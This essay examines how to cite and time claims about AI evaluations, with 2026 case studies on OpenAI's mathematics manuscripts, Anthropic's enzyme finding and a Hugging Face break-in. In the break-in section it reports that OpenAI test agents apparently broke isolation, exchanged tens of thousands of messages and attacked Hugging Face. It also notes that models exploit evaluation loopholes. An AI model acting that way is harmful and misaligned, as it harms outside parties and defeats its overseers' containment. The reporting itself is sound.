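A test can also become impossible to repeat because the model behind a name has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June by asking each whether certain numbers were prime. In the first draft of the paper, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Someone who tested the March version and recorded its name only as "GPT-4" could not have explained why a colleague got such different answers that summer.

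The result also changed, after critics noticed that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks without checking anything. Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, and in their revised paper they reported a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The model had changed, but the draft greatly exaggerated its loss of ability. Both findings were possible only because OpenAI had kept the March version available under a dated name.

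Results are harder to correct once a model is withdrawn, as with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after Anthropic shut them down. Even if a model stays available, an evaluator may have tested a version that customers never get. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. On its page, METR labels the model "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which at least gives readers a reason not to assume that the result describes the later model.

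### Version numbers, logs, snapshots and notices

Version numbers are the simplest remedy. A reader who sees "FrontierMath v2" knows that an older score may come from a different set of problems. But publishers don't always change the version number when the results change. METR's January values and its lower values from March are both labeled "Time Horizon 1.1", so readers can't tell which values a citation refers to if it gives only the version.

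A change log fills that gap if it is specific. METR's log dates each addition and correction, and its entry for 3 March mentions a regularization mistake "that affected our measurements". The entry doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, which METR explained in a separate note on 20 March. A log that listed the old and new values for each model would let a writer correct an article quickly. METR also publishes its data and code, so a reader with some skill can recalculate the horizons.

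Reports can use dated snapshots of both models and web pages. A model snapshot lets other people repeat a test for as long as the developer keeps it running, which may be only a year or two. A page snapshot is easier to keep and shows what the writer saw. Forlini used archived copies of this kind to catch OpenAI changing figures in its launch post.

Notices on superseded pages, such as METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours, help only people who go back to the source, not those who see the number in a news story, a slide or another paper. Periodic reports can publish supplements instead, as the *International AI Safety Report* does with its Key Updates, but readers of the old edition still need to know the supplement exists.

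Retraction is the strongest remedy, and it is usually too strong for a result that changes. Journals retract papers whose findings nobody should rely on, but a horizon that is 20% too high only needs a correction. Retraction would be reasonable for a score that came entirely from a broken answer key. OpenAI's rejection of SWE-bench Verified had some of the same effect for future tests, but it left years of published scores in place without a warning.

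### A citation with its versions

No publisher uses all these remedies consistently, so writers have to record some of the information themselves. A citation for GPT-5.6 Sol could read:

> In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40), counting cheating as failure, but did not consider the estimate robust. METR used its ReAct harness and Time Horizon 1.1, as corrected on 3 March 2026. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" one. METR does not state which version produced the estimate or what reasoning setting it used. The source was accessed on 30 November 2026, and a copy was saved.

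If writers had cited the earlier results this way, readers would have noticed most of the failures, though they could not have fixed all of them.

| What went wrong | Would this kind of citation reveal it? | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| METR changed its tasks and corrected its curve | Yes, from the test version and the date of the correction | Supply the new value |
| FrontierMath and SWE-bench had faulty problems | Yes, once someone had published the fault | Warn anyone before that |
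| ARC Prize revised its launch scores | Yes, from the access date and the saved copy | Show why the score changed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended on how METR counted cheating | Yes, because the rule is in the sentence | Show which rule is best |
| METR ran out of hard tasks | Partly, from the wide interval and METR's own warning | Say how capable the model really is |
| GPT-4 changed under the same name | Yes, if the citation had the dated version | Keep the old version available |

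The two gaps in the example, the model version and the reasoning setting, are worth stating in the citation. A reader who later gets a different result will then know that either could be the reason. Leaving the gaps unmentioned would suggest that the settings were the usual ones.

Most of this can go in a reference or a linked note, since it is too long for a newspaper paragraph. The rule for cheating, the interval and METR's doubts should stay in the sentence, because leaving them out would change what a reader concludes from the number. The writer should also save the page on the day of access, because the date is of little use if METR later replaces the text and nobody has kept a copy.

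## Publishing early or waiting for proof

A full citation lets readers see what a claim rested on, but the writer still has to decide when to publish the claim. Writers who publish on a model's release day will sometimes be wrong, but if they wait for an independent study, the model may already have a successor by the time they publish. Whether it is worse to be wrong or late depends on the claim.

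### A small model of the choice

The model in this section is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from the literature. It uses four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the claim is true;
- *B*, the value to readers of a true claim published now;
- *C*, the harm done by a false claim published now;
- *s*, the share of *B* that survives if the writer waits for proof.

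Suppose that waiting removes all error, so the writer eventually publishes the claim if it is true and drops it if it is false. On average, publishing now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting is worth *psB*. Publishing now is therefore better when

*pB*(1 − *s*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is what readers lose through the delay, and the right side is the harm that the delay prevents.

Take a claim that is 80% likely to be true, with *B* = *C* = 1. If the claim would keep half its value after the wait, the writer should publish now, because 0.4 is more than 0.2. If it would keep 90%, the writer should wait, because 0.08 is less than 0.2. The writer should also wait if the claim would keep half its value but would do three times as much harm if false, because 0.4 is less than 0.6.

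Solving for *p* gives the confidence a writer needs before publishing:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*(1 − *s*))

In the three examples this is 67%, 91% and 86%. Requiring the same strength of evidence for every claim will be too strict for some claims and too lax for others.

The same evidence can justify publishing a warning now but delaying a reassurance. Suppose a writer thinks it equally likely that the imaginary model Corvid 3 can or can't break into company networks, and that half the value of either claim would survive a delay. A true warning lets companies protect themselves (*B* = 10), while a false one wastes a few days (*C* = 1). The writer should publish the warning now, because the expected benefit of not waiting (0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5) is greater than the expected harm from a false claim (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). A true reassurance saves a little trouble (*B* = 1), while a false one leaves networks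 exposed (*C* = 10). The writer should wait to publish it, because the expected benefit of not waiting is 0.25 and the expected harm is 5.

### What a label changes

A provisional claim is one that a writer publishes with a label stating what evidence supports it and what is still missing. The usual argument for such labels is that they lower *C*, because people rely less on a claim if they know nobody has confirmed it. In the example where *C* was 3, a label that halved the harm would reduce the right side from 0.6 to 0.3. The left side is 0.4, so the writer could publish at once.

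However, readers who discount a claim also gain less from it if it is true. If the label halves both the early benefit and the harm, the writer should still wait. A label justifies earlier publication only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit.

The word "unconfirmed" probably makes readers doubt every part of a claim equally. A more useful label would be "One researcher reports two break-ins in ten attempts, using her own harness. Nobody has repeated the test." A company could respond by restricting Corvid 3's network access for a week, which would do little harm if the report turned out to be wrong.

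### Where the assumptions fail

Waiting seldom removes all error. If it catches only half of the false claims, and the rest do just as much harm later, the benefit of waiting is halved. In the example with *C* = 3, this makes publishing now the better choice. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous ability even if they take more time.

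Sometimes the proof is never published. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report on the company's pace of research, and readers could wait years for that evidence because nothing obliges Anthropic to release it.

The model also assumes that *p* is known and that the publisher cares about everyone affected. But a developer gets much of the benefit when a claim about its own AI model is true, while outsiders bear much of the harm when the claim is false. A developer that counted only a fifth of the harm in the last example would compare 0.4 with 0.12 and publish, though the public would be better off if it waited.

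Publishing a claim with its evidence can get it checked sooner, and an expert may then find an error in an afternoon. But a developer that publishes hundreds of claims at once can delay those checks by giving the same experts more than they can read.

### The evidence dilemma in policy

Governments face a version of this choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Entrenchment matters because a mistaken rule does much less damage if the government can easily repeal it.

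The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't recommend particular policies, but it describes a case of companies acting without proof of danger. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This seems sensible, since a company can remove an unnecessary safeguard later.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of waiting. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Such calls are common in AI policy too, including a piece they cite from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

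The historical comparison doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere, and a badly designed rule can do real damage. The stronger part of their argument is that regulators should first make the risks easier to find and study. Waiting won't bring proof any closer if nobody has to test a model or report an accident.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that policy should rest on evidence and also produce more of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends "evidence-generating policy". It notes that medicine can often require randomised trials, but that the science of testing AI is too immature for such a standard, so the report also accepts other kinds of systematic analysis.

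All three positions value evidence but disagree mainly over what to do before it arrives. That depends on how easily an early decision can be reversed and whether waiting will produce any evidence. Writers can ask the same two questions about a claim, and three cases from 2026 show how much the answers vary.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven with a $1 million prize. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described the result on a call with reporters before publishing the proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems, published preprints with proofs that anyone could check by computer.

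The two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) said the dispute raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. More than 8,000 people signed a statement criticising OpenAI for rushing the announcement, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

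AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians, then issued advice to AI companies after more than 600 people replied to its survey. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group points out that mathematicians normally understand their own proofs, check them and take responsibility for them. It would prefer that companies not test advanced problems on private models, but since they do, it recommends how to release the results.

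OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. For many of them, it included proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean file contains the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what came before. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust OpenAI or its model to know that the formal proof is valid.

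People still have to check some things that Lean does not. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that an author can add extra axioms, leave a gap marked as unfinished, or prove a formal statement that differs from the famous conjecture. For example, someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might accidentally count 1 as a prime. Lean would then correctly accept a proof of an easier statement.

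About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Once an expert confirms that the formal statement matches the result, *p* is close to 1 and there is little reason to delay publication.

For the others, waiting is mostly the better choice under the model. A theorem keeps nearly all its value for a few months, so *s* is high. At *s* = 0.9 with equal benefit and harm, OpenAI should have been at least 91% sure of each result before publishing it. OpenAI had written in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

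OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publication. It also revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Earlier in the year, Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, had warned that errors would spread as people built new results on faulty ones, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. In this case, the error had spread to two manuscripts before anyone outside OpenAI could read them.

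Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's account is right, the company could have caught the error before publication by waiting one more day.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake but have found few. This is some evidence, but only for papers that someone has read closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven of them relevant, and found that just one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician was overwhelmed by the list of abstracts alone, which is about 40 pages long. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also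 expects errors, some possibly serious.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the machine-checked results first. This would probably have been better, since the other results would have lost very little value by waiting. The delay would have mattered mainly to a mathematician about to spend a year on a problem that OpenAI may have solved, because early news is much more useful to that person than later news, even if the proof is uncertain.

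The same manuscripts also support the claim that a model can settle open research problems, and for this claim waiting to publish does more harm. Even if every result without a Lean proof were wrong, the results with one would be strong evidence for it, provided the formal statements are right and the problems were really open. Policymakers might want to know that within days.

However, Lean can't show how the model found a proof. OpenAI said a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland considers such claims unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI hasn't named the model, so readers can't tie a claim about its abilities to a specific version.

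Lean also cannot establish that an idea is new. Scientific American reported that when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, experts found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

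### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic announced on 23 September that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent found a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The repeating DNA looked a little like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

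A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work on the system, that it does not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team can't see them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives both accounts.

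The two accounts don't contradict each other on whether the system was already known, since Anthropic spoke of published work and Mestre's was unpublished. The announcement and the dispute involve several claims, and waiting would help with some more than others.

| Claim | Evidence in autumn 2026 | What waiting could add |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated DNA sits beside the enzyme's gene | Anthropic's preprint; Mestre says that his group found the same thing | A check of the sequences by someone else |
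| The system can edit genes | None so far; Anthropic's first experiments suggest only that it might be programmable | Laboratory work that shows what the system does |
| Nobody had found it before | Disputed | Mestre's manuscripts and dated records |
| Claude found it without help from Mestre's work | Anthropic's statement about its training data; no established evidence against it | Little, unless Anthropic lets outsiders inspect its records |

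The claim about gene editing has the highest *s*. Any therapy is a long way off, so patients would have lost almost nothing if Anthropic had waited until it knew what the system does. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". It was fair to call the finding preliminary, but by mentioning gene editing he invited listeners to think about an application for which nobody had any direct evidence.

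Early publication had the clear benefit of prompting Mestre to come forward. But he bore most of the harm, since his group had yet to publish and may now lose credit for the discovery. A strict sourcing rule would have made this worse. Anthropic's preprint was the only source to cite, so an editor who ignored unpublished work would have credited the discovery to Anthropic alone.

A writer in late September could have published this: "Anthropic reports that its AI agents found an uncharacterised enzyme system in viruses. A Copenhagen researcher says his group had already found it in unpublished work. Nobody has shown what the system does."

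### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published reports on 26 August, 41 days after the first disclosure.

Hugging Face was right to report the break-in before anyone could explain what had happened, because *s* was very low for the bare fact that it had occurred. People who used the site needed to know at once so that they could look for damage, and a company reporting its own security failure is unlikely to have invented it.

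Naming the attacker required more caution. A wrong guess in the first few days could have damaged an innocent company or country, and OpenAI needed only four more days to reach a probable answer. After that, waiting left other developers without a warning. They were running similar tests and could have checked whether their agents were doing the same.

The agents' motive took longest to establish. In August, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test, which was an obvious guess. It also reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have worked this out from the July disclosure. Any citation should keep METR's word "seemed", especially because the investigators had left much of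 their analysis to AI agents that they considered unreliable.

An article published on 17 July could therefore have contained one sentence that needed no delay, one that was three days premature and one that was nearly six weeks premature. Delaying the whole article would have been a poor way to deal with the last two.

### Four rules for unproved claims

Editors have at least four options when a claim lacks proof. They can delete it until an independent source supports it. They can allow it if it is dated and attributed to a named source. They can grade the evidence, as the IPCC does, or as doctors do with the GRADE system, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Or they can publish the claim provisionally and set a date to review it.

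| Rule | OpenAI's manuscripts | Anthropic's enzyme | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing appears until mathematicians confirm a result, unless the editor accepts Lean proofs as independent support | Neither account of who found the system appears | The break-in appears if the editor trusts Hugging Face; the motive waits until 26 August |
| Attribute and date | "On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that it says contain new results" | Anthropic's claim and Mestre's appear side by side | "On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in" |
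| Grade | High certainty for results with a checked Lean proof, lower for the rest | Moderate for the DNA pattern, very low for gene editing | High for the break-in, low for any motive proposed in July |
| Provisional, with a review date | The results without Lean proofs appear as unchecked; the editor looks again after three months | The editor looks again after six months, or when Mestre publishes | The editor looks again after a week, and when the investigators report |

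Deletion is the right choice when a claim is probably false. Even if waiting would destroy all its value (*s* = 0), under the model, publishing is better only when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is 50% if benefit and harm are equal. But the deletion rule excludes claims that are probably true and urgent just as it excludes rumours.

Attribution takes the least work and suits the enzyme dispute well, because the reader there most needs to know who claims what. It helps less with the manuscripts, because "OpenAI says" applies equally to a theorem that a computer has checked and one that nobody outside the company has read.

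Grades preserve that difference, but someone qualified has to assign them. An editor can easily find out whether a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, but judging a long proof that has no Lean version may take an expert months, so many grades would describe how little anyone has checked. Grades also go out of date. For example, the right grade for the claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face changed between 16 and 20 July.

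A review date keeps a provisional claim from going unchecked, if somebody keeps to it. A publication that issued ten provisional claims a week and reviewed each after three months would have about 130 awaiting review at any time. If it skipped the reviews, readers might assume that an old provisional claim had been checked and had held up. It therefore makes sense to reserve review dates for claims that people are likely to act on, and to combine them with attribution, which takes almost no effort.

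### Whether dated claims stay true

Another reason to attribute and date a result is that, as Iacono argued, a dated result should outlast a claim that AI can't do something. The recent history of AI in mathematics largely supports this.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

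GPT-5's ten "solutions" to Erdős problems in October 2025 came from existing papers, and that statement is still true. A sceptic could have concluded more broadly that AI can't solve open Erdős problems, but that claim would have been disproved within about three months. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, solved problem 728 on Bloom's list more or less autonomously, as the mathematician Terence Tao publicly acknowledged. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Erdős had proposed in 1946, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Days later, researchers at Google DeepMind claimed to have solved nine more Erdős problems.

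But Weil's claim was false from the start, even though it named a model, a result and a time. Dating a claim keeps it from becoming outdated but doesn't correct errors in the evidence.

Some claims about what AI can't do will hold for every future model. For example, mathematicians had proved by 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Most claims that AI "cannot" do something rest instead on a failed test, and a writer can make them safer by naming the newest model that failed and the date.

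A true sentence can leave readers with a false belief. Someone who reads in 2027 that a model failed a test in 2025 may assume that AI still fails it, since people rarely mention old failures unless they are still relevant. If the writer knows that newer models exist and nobody has tested them, the sentence should include that.

### Whether readers notice labels

All the rules except deletion depend on readers noticing the qualifications. If they don't, the label doesn't reduce *C*. Suppose a false claim does harm of 3 to a reader who misses the label and 1 to a reader who notices it. With *p* = 0.8, *B* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, publishing is better only if the average harm is below 2, so more than half of the readers have to notice the label.

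The best experimental evidence comes from *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), in which the psychologists Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle found that people without scientific training considered findings labelled as preprints just as credible as findings from peer-reviewed articles. People trusted the preprints less when the researchers added a brief explanation of preprints and peer review. However, the participants read this explanation as part of a study, and people skimming the news might well skip it.

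Qualifications also get lost before they reach the reader. In its repository, OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean proofs for "many" of the results but omits this warning. Engadget then reported that the advisory group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs, while IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

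Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* includes Amodei's word "preliminary" in a subheading and explains that the system's function is unknown and that other scientists had not reviewed the work, but its headline omits these caveats. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. Investors may have ignored the caveats, or they may have noticed them and still thought the news was bad for those companies.

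These examples show that labels can disappear, but not how often. IBTimes Australia put the experts' caution in its headline, so labels don't always get lost. A label is harder to drop if the sentence doesn't work without it. A journalist who shortens "Anthropic found a new gene-editing system (preliminary)" will probably cut the word in brackets. Anyone who wants to turn "Anthropic found an enzyme system whose function nobody knows" into a claim about gene editing has to add that claim themselves.
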